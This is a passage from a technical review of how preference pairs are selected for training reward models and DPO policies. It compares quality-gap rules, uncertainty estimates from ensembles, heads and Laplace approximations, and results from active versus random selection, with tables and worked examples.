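Geng and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in logistic regression. A student model learns to prefer a stronger teacher's answers to a weaker one's. Each teacher's weights are partly right and partly wrong. Subtracting the weaker teacher's weights from the stronger one's gives a vector that points towards the true weights on balance, however poor both teachers are. Training on this difference helps unless the teachers' leftover errors reinforce the student's own, which is unlikely when there are many dimensions.

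They then tried the idea on Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models after pretraining. The original recipe collects answers from strong models and pays about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model but, instead of using a judge, treated every answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as better than the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data.

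To find out how large the difference in quality should be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, always preferring the larger model. They had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average score gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Two of the datasets made the policy worse than before training. Both preferred the 72B model, one over the 32B model and the other over the 14B model. During DPO, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most damage when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then discourages good behaviour.

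These results support a moderate gap over the largest possible one. But the size of the gap may not be the cause, because each gap came from a different pair of models, which differ in style as well as quality. The study also didn't train a reward model, and pairs that help a policy can be poor training data for a reward model.

### Nine selection rules on one pool of answers

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests both outcomes. For each of about 60,000 prompts, it collects answers from 30 open models in 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Twenty small networks, attached to a frozen reward model that already predicted preferences well, each predict an answer's reward. The average of their predictions is the estimate, and the spread gives an upper and a lower bound. A selection rule picks two answers, Qwen 3 235B judges which is better, and the networks retrain after every 64 prompts. For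 each quality the judge scores, the researchers average the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gives each digit. The resulting scores are fractional, which almost eliminates ties.

Four of the nine rules don't use the estimated rewards. One picks two answers at random. Another applies the UltraFeedback rule described earlier to four random answers. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen, which applies the delta learning hypothesis, always labels the answer from Qwen 3 32B as better than the one from Qwen 3 0.6B, so it needs no judge.

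Three more rules come from research on duelling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly compares two options. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) and MaxMinLCB are designed to find strong answers, so they usually compare two good ones.

The last two rules are new, and both look for large gaps. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) works as follows:

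1. Draw a random value for each answer between its lower and upper bounds, and take the answer with the highest value.
2. Draw new values, and take the answer with the lowest.
3. If both draws give the same answer, repeat step 2. After a set number of failures, choose the second answer at random.

DeltaUCB is deterministic. For every possible pair, it subtracts the lower bound of one answer from the upper bound of the other, and it picks the pair with the largest difference. This usually pairs the answer that could be the best with the one that could be the worst.

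Suppose a pool has three answers with estimated rewards of 2.0 ± 0.3 for A, 1.2 ± 1.2 for B and −0.5 ± 0.4 for C. The table shows which pair each rule selects.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Range of possible gaps | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | −0.7 to 2.3 | InfoMax; the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun |
| A and C | 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.2 | DRTS, five times in six |
| B and C | 1.7 | 0.1 to 3.3 | DeltaUCB; DRTS, one time in six |

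Rules that select for uncertainty compare the two answers when either could win. DRTS and DeltaUCB always include C, which is almost certain to lose. DeltaUCB pairs C with B because B might turn out to be excellent, so it still does some exploring.

The new reward model and the DPO policy trained on each rule's pairs both started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The researchers tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, which measures reward accuracy on topics such as factuality, mathematics and safety. The downstream figure is the policy's average gain on four benchmarks: GSM8K for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, TruthfulQA, and AlpacaEval 2 for general answers. Before training, the scores were 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and 0.506 downstream.

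| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Score of preferred answer | Score gap | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Downstream gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.5 | 1.0 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4.7 | 0.9 | +0.287 | +0.036 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.9 | 3.3 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.5 | 1.6 | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.7 | 0.5 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.9 | 0.3 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
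| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.9 | 0.2 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 | 2.6 | +0.339 | +0.120 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and 0.008 downstream as meaningful. By that standard, large gaps clearly helped the policy. The four rules with score gaps above 1.5 each gained at least 0.111, while the others gained at most 0.046. But among those four, a larger gap didn't bring a larger gain. MaxMin had twice the gap of DeltaQwen but a smaller gain, which fits the plateau that Geng and colleagues found.

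Reward accuracy is less closely related to the quality gap. DeltaQwen had a large gap and produced by far the worst reward model. Because it always compares the same two models, a reward model could do well on its pairs by recognising which model wrote each answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* likewise attributes the poor result to a lack of diversity. InfoMax had a small gap but scored 0.019 higher than random choice, just short of a meaningful difference. DTS and MaxMinLCB scored lower than random choice, perhaps because a reward model trained mostly on excellent answers learns little about bad ones.

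DPO also needed fewer pairs when the gaps were large. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

### How well the gains hold up

The advantage in reward accuracy mostly disappears when the experiment is repeated. Over five runs with different random seeds, DeltaUCB gained 0.282 on average and DRTS 0.277, compared with 0.278 for random choice in the main experiment. Some of the drop may be due to tuning, because the researchers tried combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one that scored best on RewardBench 2 itself, while random choice has no such settings to tune. With the prompts from Tülu 3, the gain from random choice (0.360) fell between those of DRTS (0.348) and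 DeltaUCB (0.383).

The downstream advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB over random choice is more reliable. Over the five seeds, DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB gained 0.101. Across four sets of prompts, neither ever gained less than 0.088, and random choice never gained more than 0.052. Much of the advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DeltaUCB gained 0.281 and random choice gained 0.077. Without that benchmark, the average gain in the main experiment is 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random choice. On IFEval, DeltaUCB did no better than random choice.

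The advantage also depends on DPO. The researchers repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, which train a policy on the same kind of pairs but use different loss functions. Random choice gained 0.123 with IPO and 0.166 with SimPO. DeltaUCB gained 0.126 and 0.175, which exceeds random choice by less than the variation between seeds. DRTS gained more, 0.158 and 0.181, and both new rules reached their best results with fewer pairs than random choice. So with these algorithms, looking for large gaps mainly reduces the number of labels needed and does less to improve the final policy.

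Close pairs didn't always fail, either. MaxMinLCB gained only 0.007 with each algorithm. DTS chose pairs with a score gap nearly as small, but it gained 0.128 with IPO, about the same as random choice.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what their rules select. Zhao and Jun have one pair of answers for each prompt and choose which prompts to label. They then test the reward model on pairs from the same dataset, where pairs that are hard to judge count as much as easy ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* labels every prompt and chooses two answers from 30. It doesn't include Zhao and Jun's rule, and the closest rule it does include is InfoMax. But InfoMax tended to select answers from small, erratic models, and its preferred answers scored only 3.7 on average. Its weak result with DPO could therefore come from the answers being poor rather than close in quality. Geng and colleagues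 also saw smaller gains when the preferred answers came from a model much weaker than the policy.

The best gap in quality also depends on the goal. Labels on pairs with an obvious winner are wasted if the reward model only has to predict which answer is better, but they can be very useful for estimating its parameters because they show how much a feature matters. Training a policy with DPO requires clear examples of what makes one answer better than another, because the policy has to become more likely to write good answers.

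The size of the gap also depends on which model measures it. DPO starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so the reward implied by its probabilities is zero for every answer and every pair is tied. A judge can therefore give two answers very different scores when the policy does not yet distinguish them. This removes part of the conflict, because the argument for uncertain pairs is about what the model being trained can predict, while the experiments with large gaps measure quality independently of that model.

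*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps pairs with a small difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, because DPO, like reward-model training, makes larger updates when the label is less expected. Selecting by update size alone would favour pairs where the policy disagrees with the label, and some of those labels will be mistakes. The rationale also doesn't account for how much the two answers differ, so it overrates near-duplicates. The method requires pairs that are already labelled, so it can save training time but not the cost of labelling.

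*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) recommends the opposite. It proves a tighter upper bound on DPO's error when the two answers in each pair differ greatly in reward and the policy already gives the better one a higher probability. But a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. Even if training does converge faster, pairs that the policy already ranks correctly may be easy to fit because they contain little new information.

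Label errors are another possible explanation, since a judge is more likely to pick the wrong answer when the two are close in quality. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares three training sets of 5,000 pairs, with score gaps of at least 3, exactly 2 and exactly 1. The sets with larger gaps consistently produced better policies, which the paper attributes to fewer harmful mistakes by the judge. But pairs with larger gaps also show a stronger contrast, which could help even if every label were correct.

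Random errors can't be the reason in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, because the judge's scores were fixed in advance and the same pair would always get the same label. A consistent bias could still do harm. For example, a judge that adds 0.3 points for length will choose wrongly whenever the longer answer is worse by less than 0.3, but never when the gap is 2. DTS and MaxMinLCB select pairs with average gaps of 0.3 and 0.2, so such a bias could reverse many of their labels.

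Geng and colleagues provide some evidence that wrong labels are only part of the explanation. The original labels in their best dataset always favoured the larger model's answer. When GPT-4o relabelled the dataset, it disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. Changing thousands of labels made almost no difference, perhaps because most of them were on pairs close in quality, where the choice matters little.

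*ξ-DPO* (2026) suggests that the best treatment of close pairs depends on the dataset. Its method gives a pair less weight once the policy separates the two answers by more than a margin, ξ. On data with small gaps and reliable rankings, a low margin worked best because it kept the informative close pairs and gave less weight to the obvious ones. Raising the margin too far made the policy much worse and led to repetitive text. On data with large gaps, a higher margin worked better because the clear pairs helped make up for close pairs with weak or incorrect rankings. This fits the explanation from label errors, but the two datasets came from different models, Llama 3 and Mistral, so they differed in more than gap size.

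The average scores in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also don't show whether its close pairs were near-duplicates or different answers that were equally good. When the pool was limited to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090. DRTS is designed to pick pairs with a large gap, so it apparently needed some weak answers in the pool to find a useful contrast. But the drop could also be the effect Geng and colleagues saw with their largest models, where DPO lowered the probability of two answers that were both better than the policy's own.

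None of these studies varies the reward gap while keeping the distance between the answers fixed, which would be needed to separate these explanations. Their strongest evidence against close pairs comes from comparing two excellent answers, with a language model as judge and DPO as the training method. That evidence applies much less to a human rater choosing between two substantially different answers that the reward model can't yet rank reliably.

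## How can a reward model tell which pairs it is unsure about?

A reward model may predict a preference of 50% because raters are evenly split or because it has too little relevant data. Suppose it has learned from hundreds of comparisons that raters split evenly between terse recipes and chatty ones. It predicts 50% for the next such pair, and one more label will hardly change that. Now suppose the pair is two answers about Welsh property law, a subject that no labelled pair has covered. The model may again predict 50%, but raters might nearly all prefer the same answer, and a few labels would show which.

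Disagreement among raters creates what statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many labels the developers buy. More labels do remove the other kind, epistemic uncertainty, so a selection rule should favor pairs where it is high. But an ordinary reward model gives only one score per answer, and a gap of zero between two scores can come from either kind of uncertainty, so the scores alone can't distinguish them.

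Raters often disagree. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, put typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%. The simulated rater in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, which imitates human preference data, gives a pair the same label twice only about 62% of the time. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say that disagreement varies widely between pairs, and that this variation often hides the model's epistemic uncertainty. They therefore suspect that choosing the pairs with predictions nearest 50% mostly finds pairs on which people disagree.

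### Comparing several predictions

The usual remedy is to train several reward models that all fit the existing labels and see where their predictions differ. The table shows what five such models might predict for four pairs.

| Pair | Chance that A wins, in each model | Outcome entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
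| Open question | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Near-tie | 0.42, 0.46, 0.5, 0.54, 0.58 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.0032 |
| Likely win | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.014 | 0.0008 |

The first two pairs have the same average prediction, 0.5, and so the same outcome entropy, 1 bit. They differ in how far the individual models' predictions are from that average. For the open question, the squared distances are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.08. Mutual information is the outcome entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models. Bıyık and colleagues used the same information gain to choose a robot's questions, but averaged over possible weights instead of models. For the open question, the models' entropies are 0.47, 0.88, 1, 0.88 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.74, so the mutual information is 0.26 bits. For the known tie, every model has an entropy of 1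 bit, so the mutual information is 0.

Both measures come from splitting the total uncertainty into an epistemic and an aleatoric part, as *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, sets out:

variance of the label = variance of the predictions + average of p(1 − p)

entropy of the average prediction = mutual information + average entropy

For the open question, these equations become 0.25 = 0.08 + 0.17 and 1 = 0.26 + 0.74, where the first term on the right of each is the epistemic part.

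It takes at least two labels on the same pair to show whether a 50% prediction reflects ignorance or a real tie. Two raters agree half the time on the known tie, but the five models predict 66% agreement on the open question, because whichever answer is better will probably win both comparisons. If A wins the first comparison, the models that favoured A become more credible, and the predicted chance that the next rater also prefers A rises from 50% to 66%. For the known tie, it stays at 50%.

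*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* compares a single reward model with a group of ten small ones after 40,000 labels. They predicted individual labels about equally well, but the group was much better at predicting several labels jointly.

### Where the different predictions come from

The most direct method is to train an ensemble of separate reward models. Gleave and Irving built theirs by copying a pretrained language model several times, giving each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, and fine-tuning the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. For each copy, they also counted a random half of the comparisons twice and left out the rest. An ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much compute to train and ten times as much storage as one model.

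Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement between the copies revealed their mistakes. To have right answers to check against, they trained one model on all the human labels, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from it. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions of human choices were still well calibrated (answers with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time), which shows that good probabilities don't guarantee good estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

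Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Starting each copy from a different pretrained model might help, but it would mean repeating pretraining, the most expensive step. They tested only summarisation, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so the correlation could be higher for larger models or other tasks.

A method that needs less computation keeps one large network, the backbone, and attaches many small networks, called heads, to its last layer. Researchers call this an epistemic neural network when an extra input, such as the head's number, selects which prediction comes out. In the version from Asghari and colleagues, each of 100 heads adds the outputs of two small networks: a prior network, whose random weights never change, and a second network that trains on the raters' labels. The heads disagree at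 random at first. Training makes the second network cancel the prior network's random contribution on answers like those the raters have judged. The heads still disagree on unfamiliar answers because training hasn't cancelled that contribution there.

All this adds less than 5% to a model of nine billion parameters, and each answer passes through the backbone only once. If the backbone never changes, developers can compute its output for every answer in advance. Melo and colleagues did this, which let them use a compressed 140-billion-parameter backbone on a single graphics processor.

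Using several heads on one backbone has the same weakness as any other last-layer method. If the backbone's features barely differ between answers with different South African presidents, every head predicts about 50%, however many heads there are, and the pair looks like a known tie.

The third method, the Laplace approximation, needs only one reward model. It treats the last-layer weights as uncertain and approximates their probability distribution by a Gaussian centred on the fitted values. The covariance matrix is M⁻¹, where M is the total Fisher information with a small number added to each diagonal entry, as in D-optimal design. The standard error of a new pair's reward gap is √(zᵀM⁻¹z), as before, and it separates the two kinds of 50%. If the gap is 0 and its standard error is 0.2, the chance that A wins is probably between 45% and 55%. If the standard error is 2, the range is 12%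 to 88%.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this calculation to a reward model after ordinary training. Inverting M takes the most computation. Some implementations leave out p(1 − p) so they can add new pairs without recomputing the old ones, but this overstates how much information the lopsided pairs provide. The method also describes only weights near a single best fit, and it misses whatever the backbone fails to capture. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the whole network's weights. Its tests use simulated control tasks, so they don't show how well this works for text.

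*RewardUQ* compares heads and last-layer Gaussians with two methods that train more of the network. One is an ensemble of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers of a frozen model. The other uses dropout, which switches off random units on each pass so that the predictions vary. Methods score higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident mistakes. The last-layer Gaussian scored highest in most settings but scored below the heads on UltraFeedback.

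The choice of starting model mattered more. The two methods with a fixed backbone did worse than the other two when all four started from a general-purpose Qwen 3 model. Those two improved greatly when they started from a version of Qwen 3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, presumably because its last layer represents more of what raters care about. Larger models brought smaller and smaller gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The study didn't use any of these estimates to choose pairs, so it can't show how many labels a better score would save.

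### Rules that look for information about the reward

In the method from Asghari and colleagues, the 16 answers to a prompt form 120 pairs, and each of the 100 heads gives a probability for each pair. A selection rule turns each pair's 100 probabilities into one score, and the pair with the highest score goes to the rater.

Entropy sampling picks the pair whose average probability is closest to 50%. It is essentially the uncertainty sampling that Zhao and Jun tested, and it can't distinguish a pair whose answers are known to be about equally good from a pair whose better answer is still unknown.

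Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) picks the pair with the highest mutual information between its label and the reward model's weights. Shen and colleagues note that when the distribution of the weights is Gaussian, reducing its entropy leads to D-optimal design. BALD scores each pair as if its label would arrive before the next pair is chosen. When Melo and colleagues used it to fill a large batch, it therefore often picked the same prompt several times.

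Asghari and colleagues pick the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. BALD and variance usually agree, and both rank the open question first by a wide margin. They disagree about the last two rows of the table, where BALD ranks the likely win above the near-tie and variance ranks it well below. A change from 91% to 99% is only eight percentage points, but it cuts the chance of an upset from one in eleven to one in a hundred. Mutual information, which BALD measures, gives weight to that change in the odds, unlike variance.

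InfoMax, one of the rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. TheMethod calculates the top of the interval from the upper bound on A's reward and the lower bound on B's, and the bottom from the opposite bounds. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* also has a rule called InfoMax, but it picks the pair for which this probability has the highest variance, as does the rule from Asghari and colleagues.

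The two versions can give opposite results for near-duplicates. Suppose five heads score "Positive." at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and give "Positive sentiment." the same scores. Every head predicts 50%, so the variance is zero and the pair goes to the bottom of the list. But the spread of each answer's scores is about 0.8. With bounds one spread from the average, the interval runs from 17% to 83%, and the pair looks highly informative. The interval is this wide because it combines a high score for one answer with a low score for the other, which no head does.

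A related problem is that a head can add the same constant to all its scores without changing its predictions. If one head's scores drift up by 3 and another's drift down by 3, each answer's reward looks very uncertain even though the heads agree on every comparison. *RewardUQ* prevents this with a training penalty that keeps scores centred on zero, a step it calls crucial but often overlooked. Rules that use choice probabilities don't need the penalty, because the constants cancel within each head.

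### Rules that look for the best answer

All the rules so far treat knowledge about any answer as equally worth having, although a policy gains little from an exact ranking of the bad ones. Suppose the heads' scores for four answers fall within these ranges:

| Answer | Average score | Range across heads |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| C | −1.0 | −2.0 to 0.0 |
| D | −1.2 | −2.2 to −0.2 |

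InfoMax compares C with D because those scores are the least certain. BALD and the variance rule would also choose this pair, unless the heads that score C highly also score D highly. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* describes choosing such pairs as a possible weakness of its own infomax rule, which can use labels on answers that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor.

Double Thompson sampling avoids this by choosing only answers that might be the best:

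1. Pick a head at random and take the answer it scores highest.
2. Pick a head at random again and take its highest-scoring answer.
3. If both are the same answer, repeat step 2. After a set number of failures (30 in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*), choose the second answer at random.

In this pool, every head ranks A or B first, so the rule compares A with B whenever it finds two different top-ranked answers. The first two steps can't select C or D, however uncertain their scores are, because even their highest possible scores are below the lowest score for B. As labels accumulate, more answers are excluded from these steps, and the remaining ones are strong and close in quality. This explains the small quality gaps that *ActiveUltraFeedback* measured for this rule. If all heads eventually rank the same answer first, step 3 pairs it with another answer at random.

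MaxMinLCB selects the same pair without random draws. For each answer, it finds the opponent against which the answer's worst-case chance of winning is lowest. A is the answer for which this lowest chance is highest, and B is the opponent found for A.

Boltzmann exploration, another rule in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, uses a single reward model and samples two answers with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores. It doesn't account for the possibility that a low score is a mistake. In one example from the paper, the simulated rater prefers the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. At some point during training, both the single model and the group of heads predicted that the second answer was better. The heads' confidence interval still included the possibility that the first was better, and their prediction was eventually corrected. After 40,000 labels, the single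 model still predicted that the second was better.

These rules suit the test in that paper, where the final system generates 100 answers and returns the one with the highest score, so errors among the other 99 rarely matter. They seem less suited to a benchmark of reward accuracy, since double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB scored low on RewardBench 2. Still, the same reward model scores every answer, so training it on a comparison of C with D could improve how it judges clarity or tone, which would also help it choose between A and B.

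### Using the policy's own gradients

DPO has no separate reward model to attach heads to, but the policy's own probabilities give an implicit reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) uses this reward to predict how likely a rater is to prefer one answer over the other, measures uncertainty from that probability, and sets a threshold to decide which pairs need a human label. This method is simple, but a probability near 50% can again mean either that the two answers are about equally good or that the model has had too little training data to predict which one raters prefer.

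Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, use gradients instead. The gradient of an answer's implicit reward lists how much the reward would change with a small change in each of the policy's parameters. If g is the gradient for one answer minus the gradient for the other, the rule picks the pair with the largest

√(gᵀV⁻¹g)

where V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs already chosen. In a linear reward model, the gradient of an answer's score is its list of features, so this becomes the standard error from the last-layer method without the p(1 − p) weights. The difference is that the gradient also covers earlier layers. Two answers that name different presidents depend on the parameters in different ways, because the policy has to produce different words, so this method has a better chance of noticing the contrast.

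In each round of their experiments, Lin and colleagues take 1,000 prompts and have the current policy write three answers to each, which gives 3,000 pairs. They compute a gradient for every answer, choose 50 pairs, label them, train the policy with DPO and start again with new answers. A full gradient would be as large as the model itself, so they compute it only for LoRA adapters and compress it to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between gradients. Compressing to fewer numbers made the results worse, and keeping more did not improve them.

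The method also rescales every gradient to length one, because the raw size depends on the length of the answer. The paper describes this bias as favouring short answers in one place and long answers in another. Rescaling removes it either way, and it improved results on long-form questions but made little difference on summaries.

The policy has to run forwards and backwards for each answer, which takes more computation than reading the scores of small heads. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels cost far more than this extra computation. They also argue against using a separate reward model to choose pairs, because different policies need different data. To test this, they fine-tuned one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on two separate sets of examples and trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for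 the other.

The theory behind the rule is less secure. Lin and colleagues adapt a bound on the error in the estimated reward gap that holds for very wide, fully connected networks, and argue that it should extend to the transformers they use. The rule also ignores how strongly the policy already favors one answer in a pair. This does no harm at the start of DPO, when every pair is tied, but later the rule can choose two very different answers even when the policy predicts the winner with near certainty.

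## Does choosing pairs by uncertainty beat choosing at random?

Published results range from no gain over random choice to matching its performance with a tenth of the labels. Much of this spread comes from differences between the experiments, such as how many candidate pairs the selection rule could choose from and whether it measured uncertainty about preferences at all.

### Early tests

Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as their raters would see, had three reward models predict the winner of each pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. To test this method, they repeated the training with random pairs and simulated labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They reported that selection helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Gleave and Irving later reported that about three quarters of the tasks improved.

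Collecting every label at the start of training was more clearly harmful. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley repeated forever.

Gleave and Irving applied ensemble disagreement to language models, using human comparisons of summaries. All 92,858 of their training comparisons already had labels, so they hid the labels and revealed 4,096 of them under each selection rule. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and used the rule to pick one. They tested uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and a form of Thompson sampling, running each five times, and none did significantly better than random choice.

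They mainly blame the weak relationship, described earlier, between the ensemble's disagreement and its errors. They also note that the comparisons may all have been about equally informative, in which case no rule for choosing pairs could have helped. The test also left little room for improvement, since a model of the same size trained on all the labels agreed with the raters only about 62% of the time.

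Two studies from 2024 were more encouraging. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, a fixed policy wrote 100 responses to each prompt, a selection rule picked two, and a simulated rater chose between them. The finished reward model then picked the best of 100 responses to each new prompt. Double Thompson sampling matched random selection with 30,000 pairs while using about a tenth as many. The infomax rule, which picks the pair with the most variable predictions, did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

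Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) tested ways of choosing pairs for DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and an 805-million-parameter Pythia to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the rater. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of several thousand prompts, and a rule chose 128 of the resulting pairs. One rule favoured prompts for which the policy's answers had high entropy, meaning it might write many different things. Another favoured pairs with the largest margin between the two answers' implicit rewards. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, against the starting model for reviews and against human summaries for Reddit.

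| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Largest margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Entropy alone added little. The margin rule did better, but it is nearly the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because it picks the pairs that the policy ranks most confidently. Muldrew and colleagues argue that these pairs are valuable when the policy is wrong, since DPO makes a large update when a label contradicts a confident ranking. They found many confident mistakes among the chosen pairs. The rule made no difference to the first 128 labels, because every margin is zero before DPO begins.

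### Random choice against seven rules

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison for reward models. Alongside random choice, they tested D-optimal design, a version of D-optimal design that counts the information from earlier batches, entropy sampling, choosing the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, and a batch version of BALD. They also tested a determinant rule that leaves out p(1 − p) and a coreset method, which looks for a small set of pairs that would give nearly the same fit as the whole pool.

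They repeated the comparison with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and with Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. Each round began with 500 random prompts. Each prompt had ten responses, which form 45 pairs, so there were 22,500 possible pairs in total, and they drew 20,000 of these as candidates. They then used a rule to pick a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs, labelled the batch with an existing reward model, and retrained the new reward model on all the pairs labelled so far.

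Nobody can check every possible batch of 500 pairs out of 20,000, so the D-optimal rules need a shortcut. Shen and colleagues start with all the candidates included and calculate how fast the determinant would fall if they reduced the weight of one pair. Up to a constant factor, this gives each pair the score

p(1 − p) dᵀM⁻¹d

where M is now the total information in the whole pool. The highest-scoring pairs form the batch. A pair scores well if its outcome is uncertain and its two responses differ in a way that few other candidates do. The method computes each score only once, however, so two pairs that would teach the same thing can both get in.

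The researchers tested each reward model on 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each. They measured how well the model's ranking of the responses agreed with the simulated rater's, and how highly the rater scored the response the model ranked first. Over five runs per setting, the two D-optimal rules scored highest on both measures, and their results varied less from run to run. Both rules also did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, while the other rules showed no clear trend.

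The set-up suited D-optimal design because the reward model's last layer had only 64 features. Even a batch of 125 pairs could cover every direction, but no batch in the study was large enough to do so with 4,096 features. The published version, *Active Reward Modeling* (2025), comes with the code and embeddings, which would let others test how much the advantage depends on the set-up.

The reward model generally learned faster under every selection rule when pairs could also include answers to different prompts, and the gain was largest with entropy sampling. One likely reason is that answers to different prompts are seldom near-duplicates, even when their scores are equal. A simulated rater makes such comparisons easily because it only compares two numbers, but a person may find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a good answer about tax.

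### How much of a tenfold saving comes from selection?

Asghari and colleagues report the largest gain. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on up to 200,000 prompts, with one label per prompt. The labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their best algorithm matched the win rate that ordinary offline training reached with 200,000.

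That comparison is between the first and last of four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | Pair the rater sees | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random samples | Once, after all the labels arrive |
| Periodic | New policy every 25,600 labels | Two random samples | From scratch after each period |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 samples | After every 64 labels |
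| Information-directed | Current policy | The two of 16 whose predicted outcome varies most across heads | After every 64 labels |

Comparing the online algorithm with the information-directed one shows the effect of selection. Both generate 16 responses per prompt and update on the same schedule, but the online algorithm sends the rater a random pair, while the information-directed one sends the pair with the highest variance. The information-directed algorithm also has a larger output layer for its main reward estimate, but this is unlikely to explain its advantage, because the larger layer didn't help the other algorithms. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring large gains.

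The step from offline to online training changes several things. Online training samples new responses and updates the reward model as the policy changes. It also trains the policy on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of 16, whereas offline training uses a random pair. Finally, it adds what the paper calls an affirmative nudge. The policy update for a response is proportional to its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half, and the nudge adds a small positive constant to this. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed unless the researchers stopped training early or lowered the learning rate.

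The tenfold saving therefore comes from the whole method, not just from how it chooses pairs. Comparing it with the periodic algorithm at 20,000 labels doesn't show how much each part contributes, because the periodic algorithm still uses the starting policy until it has collected 25,600 labels.

The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

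win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

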